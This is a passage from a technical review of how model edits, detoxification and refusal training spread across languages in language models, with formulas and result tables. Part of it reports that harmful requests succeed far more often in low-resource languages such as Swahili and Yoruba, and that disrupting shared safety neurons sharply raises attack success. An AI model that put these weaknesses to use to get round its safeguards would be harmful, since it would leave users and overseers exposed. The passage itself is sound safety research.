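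### How an edit changes the weights

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, treat part of the model as a lookup table. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose last weight matrix W turns one vector into another. The incoming vector, or key, identifies a subject such as the United Kingdom. The outgoing vector, or value, carries what the model recalls about it. A ROME edit has three steps:

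1. Find the layer. Researchers intervene on the activations in different layers to see which ones affect whether the model recalls the fact. These are usually MLP layers in the middle of the model.
2. Compute the new value. They record the subject's key k, then search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Write the change into W, disturbing other facts as little as possible.

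The third step has an exact solution:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk

Here r is the change needed in the layer's output, and C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. The factor C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that many other keys use. MEMIT makes many edits at once and divides them among several layers. A later method, AlphaEdit, blocks changes along the directions that existing keys use most.

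The first step is less secure than the other two. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, note that the best layer to edit may not be the one where the model stores the fact, and they choose layers by trying several.

### One fact and several questions

*Breaking Boundaries* (Banerjee, Halder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister until someone edits it to name Keir Starmer. Repeating the edited question tests reliability, the basic measure of success. Asking who leads the British government tests generality, because the wording is new but the answer should be the same. Asking in Chinese tests generality across languages. Asking for the capital of France tests locality, because that answer shouldn't change.

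*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports these tests on 1,037 facts. The table shows the results of English ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra Chinese training. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share some tokens with the correct one.

| Question | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question in English | 99.0 | 97.2% |
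| Paraphrase in English | 94.6 | 87.9% |
| Paraphrase in Chinese | 26.7 | 6.8% |
| Unrelated question in English | 92.5 | 81.5% |
| Unrelated question in Chinese | 89.1 | 67.6% |

Even the F1 of 26.7 in Chinese probably overstates how far the edits spread. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 22.1 on the same Chinese questions, although it had mostly failed to change the answers in English. The model can apparently get that much partial credit without learning the new fact.

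When Wang and colleagues put the edited English fact in the prompt instead of the weights, exact match on the Chinese questions rose to 69.7%. Locality was poor, with exact match on unrelated Chinese questions falling to 6.8%. But the result suggests that the model can use an English fact in Chinese, and that the ROME edit doesn't take effect on the Chinese form of the question.

### Script as the early explanation

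Several studies in 2024 concluded that script largely determines where an edit spreads. For *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) trained three small models to label statements as supported or refuted. They flipped the label of one statement in one language and checked how the models labelled a paraphrase of it in six languages. They used MEND, in which a second network computes the weight change, so their results don't cover ROME or MEMIT.

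The main results are for mBERT after training on English statements. Edits carried over 90.04% of the time between Latin-script languages (English, French and Spanish) and 78.38% of the time between Indic ones (Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali). The Latin-script cells in the paper's table average 90.40%, so the published figure may contain swapped digits. Between the two groups, the average was about 60%, where random guessing between two labels would score 50%. XLM-R showed a similar pattern.

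But Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali each have their own script. By script alone, Hindi is as far from Bengali as from English, yet edits carried over much better within the Indic group than between the groups. The three languages are closely related, so ancestry or shared vocabulary explains the result better than script does. The difference between the rates within each group also depends on which layers are edited. Edits to the first four layers carried over 90% of the time among the Latin-script languages and 70% among the Indic ones, while the rates for edits to the last four layers were 92% and 90%.

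The third model, a small version of BLOOM, behaved differently. Its scores depended mainly on the script of the language used to train it for the labelling task, whichever language the edit was in. When the model had been trained in English, edits made in Gujarati worked on Gujarati paraphrases only 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the layers, so there was often no successful edit to carry over to other languages.

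In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) studied larger models, with 7 billion parameters, in 13 languages. They used ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning to replace true answers with false ones, then counted how often the false answer appeared in other languages. The highest average for any model was 37.6% between languages in the same script family and 8.4% between languages in different script families. The 8.4% came from the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, in which 28% of Italian edits carried over to Hindi. The researchers count Hindi and Bengali as sharing a script, so their categories also mix script with ancestry.

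They also found that a model can answer a question correctly in two languages without storing the fact in a shared form. Models were more likely to answer the same questions correctly in a Cyrillic and a Latin-script language than in two Cyrillic ones, but edits spread better between the Cyrillic languages. Correct answers in both languages before an edit are therefore a poor guide to whether the edit will spread between them.

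One of their comparisons helps separate the effect of script from the effect of how much training text a language has. In a version of Mistral further pretrained on Hebrew and English, 10% of Hebrew edits transferred to English and 6% of English edits transferred to Hebrew, up from less than 2% each way in the original. More Hebrew text helped, but edits still transferred much less than they typically did between Latin-script languages in the original Mistral.

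Questions that require reasoning from an edited fact are harder still. For example, a model with a new prime minister should also change its answer about where the prime minister was born. Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* that ROME and MEMIT scored below 5% on such questions, averaged over eight languages, which is too low to compare scripts. They found a script gap in a system that looks up edits in an external memory, with accuracy of about 20% for edits in Latin-script languages and 11% for the others. Edits in Swahili, a low-resource language written in Latin letters, did better in that system than edits in Chinese, Russian or Hindi. Because the system leaves the model's weights unchanged, these results are evidence about its search tool and don't show how a weight change spreads.

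### Two ways for an edit to fail

More recent work compares the weight changes from edits in different languages. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts rooted in Chinese culture and edited them in Chinese, English or both. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, Chinese edits gave 63.2% accuracy in Chinese, and English edits gave 75.5% in English. Editing in both languages gave 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English, almost the same as editing in each alone. The vectors for the Chinese and English edits were nearly at right angles, so each edit did little to help or hinder the other.

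Verma and colleagues, in November 2026, worked out why this happens. Suppose an edit in English uses key k₁ and adds r₁ to the layer's output. When someone asks the question in another language, the subject produces a different key, k₂, and the edit adds only αr₁, where

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

If the keys are identical, α is 1 and the whole edit gets through. If α is 0, the edit has no effect on that language at this layer. An edit made directly in the other language (a native edit) would have added a different vector, r₂. Part of r₂ lies along the English edit and equals γr₁, and the rest, r⊥, is at right angles to it. The squared gap between what the language needs and what it gets is then

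‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The formula separates two ways an edit can fail in the other language. The edit can move that language's representation too little, which makes the first term large when γ is well above α. It can also move the representation in a different direction from a native edit, which makes the second term large.

The next table gives average values for English ROME edits in Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training intended to align the languages. Mismatch is the length of r⊥ divided by the length of r₁. Success is the share of cases in which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

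| Test language | α before | α after | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.861 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.901 | 0.952 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 0.882 | 0.941 | 46.7% | 59.2% |

Before alignment, α was much higher for German than for the other languages, as most surface distances would predict. Verma and colleagues suggest that Chinese ranks above Hindi and Urdu because it shares English word order. Chinese also has far more text online than Urdu, and four languages are too few to tell these explanations apart.

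The directional mismatch doesn't follow surface distance in the same way. It was large for every language, and slightly larger for German than for Hindi or Urdu. It also accounts for most of the error. For German, using average values, the first term of the formula is about 0.07 and the second is about 0.83. So surface distance may help predict how much of an edit transfers, but it is little help in predicting the directional mismatch.

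Verma and colleagues checked whether they had edited the wrong layer. Even when they picked the best of seven layers separately for each fact and language, the average mismatch remained between 0.77 and 0.80. When they tried to predict the change each language needed from the English change, they explained less than 4% of the variance at the layer they had edited.

A smaller test on 21 facts compared translations with English rewordings. The mismatch was 0.72 for an English paraphrase and 0.83 for an English sentence that reversed the relation, such as "Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y". For translations, it was 0.83 in German, 0.94 in Hindi and 1.03 in Chinese. The reversed sentence has almost the same tokens as the original, so token overlap would predict a much smaller mismatch for it than for the German translation. Distance still seems to matter for Hindi and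 Chinese, whose mismatch was clearly larger than the paraphrase's.

### Why alignment doesn't reliably help

Bringing the languages' representations together did not consistently improve editing success, which suggests that the problem is not only that edits don't reach other languages. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 to produce similar activations for the same fact in different languages and different activations for different facts. This raised α greatly in all four languages, but success rose in Urdu and Chinese, barely changed in Hindi, and fell in German. In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, success with ROME fell in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer. The aligned Llama also lost 4 to 8 percentage points on a test of reasoning in five languages.

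The formula suggests one reason a higher α may not help. After alignment, γ for German was 0.49, so an α of 0.86 moved the representation too far along the English direction. In all four languages, α went from below γ to well above it.

However, the gap only weakly predicts success. Applying the formula to the average values shows that alignment slightly reduced the total gap in German, where success fell, and increased it in Urdu, where success rose. Across individual facts and layers, larger gaps went with larger shortfalls relative to a native edit, but the rank correlations were only 0.11 to 0.22.

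The success score doesn't account for which answer the model preferred before the edit, so it can overstate how well an edit spread. Hindi scored 49.6%, even though English edits slightly lowered the new answer's probability relative to the old answer's in Hindi. The change in the ratio of these two probabilities is a better measure of spread.

### Do edits spread like refusals?

Verma and colleagues report that change for every pair of languages. The table gives the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio for ROME edits in Gemma 3 4B. Zero means no change, and higher numbers mean a stronger shift towards the new answer.

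| Edited in | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.58 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| German | 2.09 | 2.78 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Hindi | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Urdu | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

No symmetric distance can predict these results, because Chinese edits shifted English answers by 0.85, while English edits shifted Chinese answers by 0.03. Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language in speech, yet they hardly affected each other, and Hindi edits had a larger effect on English than on Urdu. In Llama, Hindi edits had almost no effect on any other language, so the exceptions also vary between models.

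When Verma and colleagues edited facts with ROME, editing in the test language itself worked best in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and test language. In refusal training, by contrast, English examples often worked better than native ones. English's advantage in the ROME matrix is mainly that edits made in other languages transfer well to it. A single curve relating spread to distance couldn't fit both behaviours, which counts against the third premise.

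This comparison is only suggestive. Both experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but they share only English and German, and all the languages in the refusal matrix use the Latin alphabet. English refusal training may also have restored behaviour the model had already learned, whereas an edit adds a false fact that is new to the model and is designed to change as little else as possible.

The scores also treat language differently. An English refusal to a Latvian request counts as safe. The editing score is based on the answer as written in the test language, so an edit that makes a model more likely to give a name in Latin letters doesn't count in Hindi. This rule could explain some of the apparent difference in spread.

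The editing method matters too. With AlphaEdit on the same Gemma model and dataset, English edits shifted the answers strongly in all five languages, by 13.8 in English and 6.1 in Chinese. On the other dataset, they failed even in English. But the method may not explain everything, because Ifergan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the results of their methods, one of which was ordinary fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would train refusals and edit facts in the same model and languages, then express each result as a share of what native training achieves. By that measure, English ROME edits had 23% of the effect on German that German edits had in Gemma, and 29% in Llama.

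## Similarity inside the model as a predictor

Anyone who can run an open model can compare the activations that two texts produce instead of the texts. Activation similarity should predict spread better than surface similarity if a fine-tune has similar effects on inputs that reach a layer as similar vectors, as the adapter formula suggests.

### Measuring whether two languages share representations

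Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. Researchers usually represent a sentence by the average of these vectors or by the last token's vector. They compare two sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine distance used for language databases is 1 minus this similarity.

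A single cosine similarity is hard to interpret because all of a model's sentence vectors may point in roughly the same direction. For example, a Korean sentence might have a similarity of 0.95 with its English translation and 0.96 with an unrelated English sentence. Bilingual sentence retrieval, which needs translations but no training, avoids this problem by comparing similarities. A researcher takes, say, 200 Korean sentences and their English translations, finds the English sentence whose activations are nearest to those of each Korean sentence, and counts how often it is the right translation. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. A high score means that the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages.

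### Detoxification in English, tested in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) proposed retrieval accuracy as a predictor of how far safety training in English will spread to other languages. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a preferred civil continuation and a dispreferred toxic one. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations per prompt, and scored these with an automatic toxicity classifier. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

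| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, including the two Llama models, whose pretraining text was mostly English. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because the adapters trained under 2% of their parameters. The text also became somewhat less fluent in all six models, and a stricter training setting reduced both toxicity and fluency further.

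To test the predictor, they measured retrieval in mGPT with 200 toxic prompts and their translations, averaging the accuracy over all layers. Toxicity fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With at most 17 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.9.

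Seven Romance and Germanic languages, including Spanish and Dutch, had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. The smallest falls were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. For detoxification, this fits the second premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that spread decreases with distance. But script, shared vocabulary, resource level and retrieval accuracy all predict larger falls in the same languages, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether retrieval accuracy adds predictive power to the other three. Czech is the most informative exception, because it improved little despite using Latin letters.

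### Neurons that respond in many languages

Li and colleagues also looked for the part of mGPT that English training had changed. The output of a multilayer perceptron is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

Each neuron j has a detector kⱼ and an output vector vⱼ. If the incoming vector x points in the detector's direction, the activation aⱼ is large and the neuron adds more of vⱼ to the model's computation, which makes certain words more likely.

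A classifier trained on English comments gave a direction associated with toxicity. mGPT has 196,608 neurons, and of the 100 whose output vectors were closest to this direction, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of the 36 promote related words in many languages at once. One promotes words about sex in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Vietnamese. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these neurons contribute to toxic text outside English.

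After English DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language. This would explain why the training's effect spread to other languages. It would also explain why retrieval predicts how much it spread, since a neuron that detects toxic English prompts will respond to Hindi ones only if they reach it as similar vectors. The evidence comes mainly from mGPT, a small model, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of DPO's effect passes through the 36 neurons.

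Detoxification may spread further across languages than refusal because it requires a simpler change. A model already produces toxic words in many languages, and training only has to weaken the neurons that promote them. To refuse, a model has to detect that a request is harmful and then produce a particular kind of response, and either step can fail in a language it represents poorly. Success is also easier to score for detoxification, because any civil continuation counts, even an irrelevant one.

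Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusals transferred poorly across languages. Some of those failures were in low-resource languages, which Li and colleagues' toxicity classifier didn't cover. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English refusal training transferred well to the other European languages they tested, so refusal and toxicity reduction may differ less in how well they transfer than they seemed to in 2024.

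### Refusal directions in different languages

For refusals, researchers usually compare the refusal directions of different languages. The refusal direction for language L, r(L), is the model's average activation on harmful requests in that language minus its average on harmless ones. If r(English) and r(German) have a cosine similarity near 1, the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones the same way in both languages.

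*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. "Safety-aligned" languages are those in which a model already refuses reliably. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of the languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) similarly reports that a direction measured in English strengthens refusals in Arabic, and vice versa, though the size of the effect varies between models.

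However, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model leaned towards answering before they computed each direction. Their result therefore shows that refusals look alike inside the model when they occur, but not that they occur equally often.

They suggest that models refuse less in some languages because harmful and harmless requests produce less distinct activations there. They measure this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each group of points is compact and far from the other group. The table compares this score with compliance in Llama 3.1 8B.

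| | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (silhouette score) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 82.9% |

English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests and the lowest compliance, as Wang and colleagues expected. But Yoruba has the second-clearest separation and by far the highest compliance. They attribute Yoruba's separation score to its harmful requests forming a compact group, though one that isn't far from the harmless requests. Even so, the score would have been a poor warning of Yoruba's high compliance.

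In October 2026, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It measured the share of refusals in one language that depended on the direction found in another. The English and Belarusian directions accounted for 56% to 100% of refusals in nearly every case, but the Belarusian direction accounted for only 13% of refusals in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction accounted for 1% of refusals in English, and neither it nor the Tajik direction accounted for any refusals in its own language.

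The study concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusals in any language. The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because the same calculation gives 63% for the Tajik direction in Belarusian and 30% in English. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik as test languages are also uncertain, since the model refused only about one request in ten in each.

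All three languages use Cyrillic letters, so script distance from English predicts the same result for each, but their refusal directions differ. At the layer where the researcher measured the English direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it and the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it. However, resource level would also have singled out Belarusian.

The angle between two directions didn't always predict their effect on behaviour. At layer 30, the English and Bashkir directions are at a right angle, so one would expect strengthening the English direction to have no effect in Bashkir, but it reduced compliance from 88% to 41%. The Bashkir direction resembles the English one in later layers (about 35 to 40), while the Tajik direction resembles it most in earlier ones. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a similarity that exists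 elsewhere in the model. The study used only one model, so other models may differ.

### A harm signal without a refusal

In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues tested whether models that comply with harmful requests fail to detect the harm. In each language, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In all three models, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, except in languages from the lowest of the four resource tiers. Yet the models often complied with harmful requests in third-tier languages such as Hindi and Turkish.

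Their explanation is that a model refuses only when its activations move far enough along the refusal direction. They compared the directions that carry information about harm in English with those in other languages. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest tier. In the third tier, the activations contain information about harm, but in a form that adds too little to the refusal signal, which corresponds to a lack of coverage. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers, which is closer to a lack of competence.

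The harmless versions had the same sentence structure as the harmful requests but different words, so a probe might separate them by topic alone. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model represents a request as harmful.

Swahili gives the strongest reason to look inside the model, because neither its script nor its resource tier would have singled it out. It uses Latin letters and belongs to the third tier, yet its attack success rate was 95% in Aya and 96% in Qwen. Inside the model, its harmful and harmless requests were much less distinct than those of other third-tier languages.

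Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a different result for Swahili. They calculated how much of the English refusal signal appears in another language's direction:

retained(L) = (r(English) · r(L)) / (r(English) · r(English))

The value is 100% if the whole English signal is present and negative if the other direction points partly the opposite way. The table shows the results for translated prompts at layer 16.

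| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Every value is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. By contrast, Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation between harmful and harmless Swahili requests along the main refusal direction in any of their models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The two teams used different prompts and different ways of choosing the direction. The ranking of languages can therefore depend on the measure a researcher picks, a weakness that internal measures share with surface distances. Oppong and colleagues also compared activations without generating any responses, so their results don't show how often the models refused.

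The signal was about as weak when native speakers rewrote the prompts to suit local culture. The rewritten and literal versions had nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. The weak signal therefore seems to come mostly from the language, not from unfamiliar cultural references.

*Who Bridges Safety?* identifies neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then traces pathways between those that activate together or affect each other in neighbouring layers. Languages that shared more of these pathways with English had lower attack success rates. In Qwen3 8B, disrupting the shared pathways raised the average rate from 33% to 92%, while disrupting the same number of random ones made no difference. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) likewise reports that high-resource languages have more safety neurons in common than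 low-resource ones do.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the weights on safety pathways, less than 1% of the total. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average attack success rate over five languages on one test from 12.3% to 2.3%, while ordinary DPO lowered it only to 11.5%. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation, because changing the shared parts changed the outcome. But the correlation is with how safe each language was before this training, not how much the training improved it.

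### Better alignment without better transfer

If similar representations cause training to spread, making them more similar should increase the spread. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this on XLM-R in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained 28 versions of the model to give translations similar activations, using four language pairs and seven combinations of training objectives. They then fine-tuned each version in English, either to label parts of speech or to classify sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

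Retrieval improved for many language pairs, but transfer hardly changed. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy at labelling parts of speech changed by −3 to +4 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, and accuracy at topic classification changed by −4 to +1 points from 88%. Neither retrieval nor cosine similarity reliably predicted which versions of the model would do better. They suggest that the weight changes that align the languages are often unrelated to those the task requires.

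When they froze the model and trained only a final layer on top, however, topic classification improved by 10 to 15 points in every version trained to match whole sentences. Similar representations evidently can help a task transfer, but fine-tuning the whole model may remove the benefit or make it unnecessary. A narrow fine-tune also changes the model's inner layers, usually through an adapter, so it is probably closer to full fine-tuning, where the results were less encouraging.

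This is stronger evidence against retrieval as an explanation of spread than as a predictor of it. A model that learned a language well in pretraining may both retrieve sentences in that language accurately and transfer training to it. Retrieval would then predict spread, as it did for detoxification, but raising the retrieval score by other means wouldn't increase spread. That would also fit the finding that alignment didn't reliably make knowledge edits spread. Veitsman and colleagues tested one small model that only labels text, so large generative models might behave differently.

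### Asking the model for a forecast

Retrieval and refusal directions require access to activations. An easier approach is to put a few training examples in the prompt and see how the model's other behaviour changes, or to ask a model what the fine-tune will do. Hunter and colleagues compared these forecasts with the actual effects of supervised fine-tuning on 24 traits. They used the instruction-tuned and base (pretrained only) versions of Qwen3.5 9B and a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super 120B.

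| Forecast based on | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned Qwen | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| An instruction in the prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift (average effect of training on other traits) | 0.58 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base Qwen | 0.67 |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |

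In-context examples worked well only for the base model. They had almost no predictive value for the finished chat model, so they are little help to a developer who wants to fine-tune one. Asking also did worse than drift, but it doesn't require results from other fine-tunes of the same model, as drift does.

The simple instruction is the most useful of the methods that take little compute, because it needs no training and it matched drift. Running the same fine-tune on other models gave the best forecast, but this may save little work unless those models are much smaller.

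Some effects were also hard to predict by reasoning about the trait. Training on cooperation made all three models comply more with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from research on human personality. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts based on that research had a correlation of 0.32 with the results.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own behaviour improves the predictions but also changes the behaviour, so it is not a simple remedy. On one test, some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from the model behaving more like other models, which made it easier to predict without consulting it.

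### Explaining spread or restating it

An internal measure explains little if it only describes where a behaviour has already spread. Refusal directions have this problem because researchers compute them in models that have already had safety training, and the claim that they are universal applies to languages in which the model already refuses. A developer would need to know how similar two languages are before refusal training and whether that similarity predicts what the training will change, but none of the studies of refusal directions tested this.

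Retrieval accuracy is closer to a forecast because it doesn't depend on how the trained model behaves. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations from before fine-tuning to predict misalignment after it.

The most careful test of such a forecast uses facts instead of languages. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on statements that pair Paris with "crab", without explaining the rule, and checked whether it also paired Munich with "crab".

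Before the fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer (Europe, for Paris) from the model's activations, and tested it on places it hadn't seen. In each of 11 models, the probe's accuracy across 70 relations had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new labels generalized. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often their subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The probe also helped predict the wrong labels, which often matched its top guesses.

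This is a true forecast, since Mehri and Schütze made the measurement in advance and it predicted new learning. It also suggests why a fine-tune can generalize between inputs with different surface forms. "Paris" and "Munich" look nothing alike, but a model can give them the same new label if their activations share a readable feature. However, a probe that learns from some places and is right about others does on a small scale what the fine-tuned model has to do, so the prediction is partly circular. The researcher also has to know which feature to probe for, which was easy for continents but may not be for an unexpected side effect of training.

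Internal similarity is therefore a better-supported explanation of spread than surface distance, especially for detoxification, where researchers found neurons that respond in many languages. It remains largely untested as a predictor of how refusal training spreads. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, like most surface distances, so on its own it can't predict whether spread will be stronger in one direction than the other.

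## Overlap of gradients as a predictor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and two inputs with similar activations in one layer may depend on different weights in later layers. Training on one input therefore may not change the model's behavior on the other. Gradient overlap measures this effect directly, and a short formula gives the effect when the weight change is small enough.

### The first-order rule

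Let f(x) be a single number that the model computes for input x, such as the log-odds that it refuses. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast f(x) changes as that weight changes. One training step on x changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to f(x). The slope is negative when the output needs to rise. The output on another input z then changes by approximately

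Δf(z) ≈ ∇f(z) · Δθ = −η · ℓ′ · (∇f(z) · ∇f(x))

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. It is large if the same weights raise both outputs, zero if the outputs depend on different weights, and negative if raising one output lowers the other. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the step size.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, divide this by the change on x itself:

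k(x→z) = (∇f(x) · ∇f(z)) / (∇f(x) · ∇f(x))

If training raises the output on x by 1, it raises the output on z by k. The measure was developed for a network that aligns satellite images with maps of buildings, but the derivation holds for any model trained by gradients. The paper also shows that, in a simple network, the dot product is a sum over the activations that both inputs produce, each weighted by how much it affects the two outputs. Activation similarity leaves out those weights, so it can be misleading when two inputs share activations that affect the output for only one of them.

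The rule also gives a reason to doubt the third premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that spread falls with distance in the same way for every behaviour. Each gradient is taken of a particular output f, so the overlap between two texts' gradients can depend on which behaviour f measures. The gradients for an English request and its Korean translation may overlap strongly when f measures refusal and hardly at all when f measures the answer to a factual question, although the distance between the two texts is the same.

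A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the overlap between two inputs becomes a table instead of a number. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out this version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of a response:

Δ log P(· | z) ≈ −η · A(z) · K(z, x) · G(x)

G is the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score on the training input. K, the only term that involves both inputs, holds the gradient overlap for every pair of token scores. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of influence may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with phrases it learned for another.

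Gradients change over the many steps of a fine-tune. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the gradient overlap between two inputs stays fairly stable throughout training in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that in language models the overlaps change during fine-tuning but their directional structure stays much the same, so values from the starting model can substitute for later ones. If that held generally, a developer could predict before training where a fine-tune will generalize.

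### An example with three features

A linear model with three features can show when surface similarity predicts spread. Its output is f(x) = θ · x, so the gradient for each input is the input itself. The features are, in order, harmful meaning, English form and the form of another language. Input A is a harmful English request, B is its translation into the other language, and C is a harmless English request.

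| Input | Features, first model | Change per unit change in A | Features, second model | Change per unit change in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful, English | (3, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 |
| B: harmful, other language | (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.2 |
| C: harmless, English | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |

In the first model, A · A is 9 + 1 = 10, A · B is 9 and A · C is 1. Training on A therefore moves B by 0.9 of A's change and C by 0.1. In the second model, the meaning feature is 0.5 instead of 3. A · A is 1.25, A · B is 0.25 and A · C is 1, so B moves by 0.2 of A's change and C by 0.8.

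Any surface distance puts A closer to C than to B, which is right for the second model but wrong for the first. Since the texts are the same in both models, no distance computed from the texts alone can be right about both. This is a problem for the second premise, that spread falls as distance grows. The example also fits the earlier finding on topic classification that overlap in spelling predicted transfer best for models that had learned least about how languages correspond.

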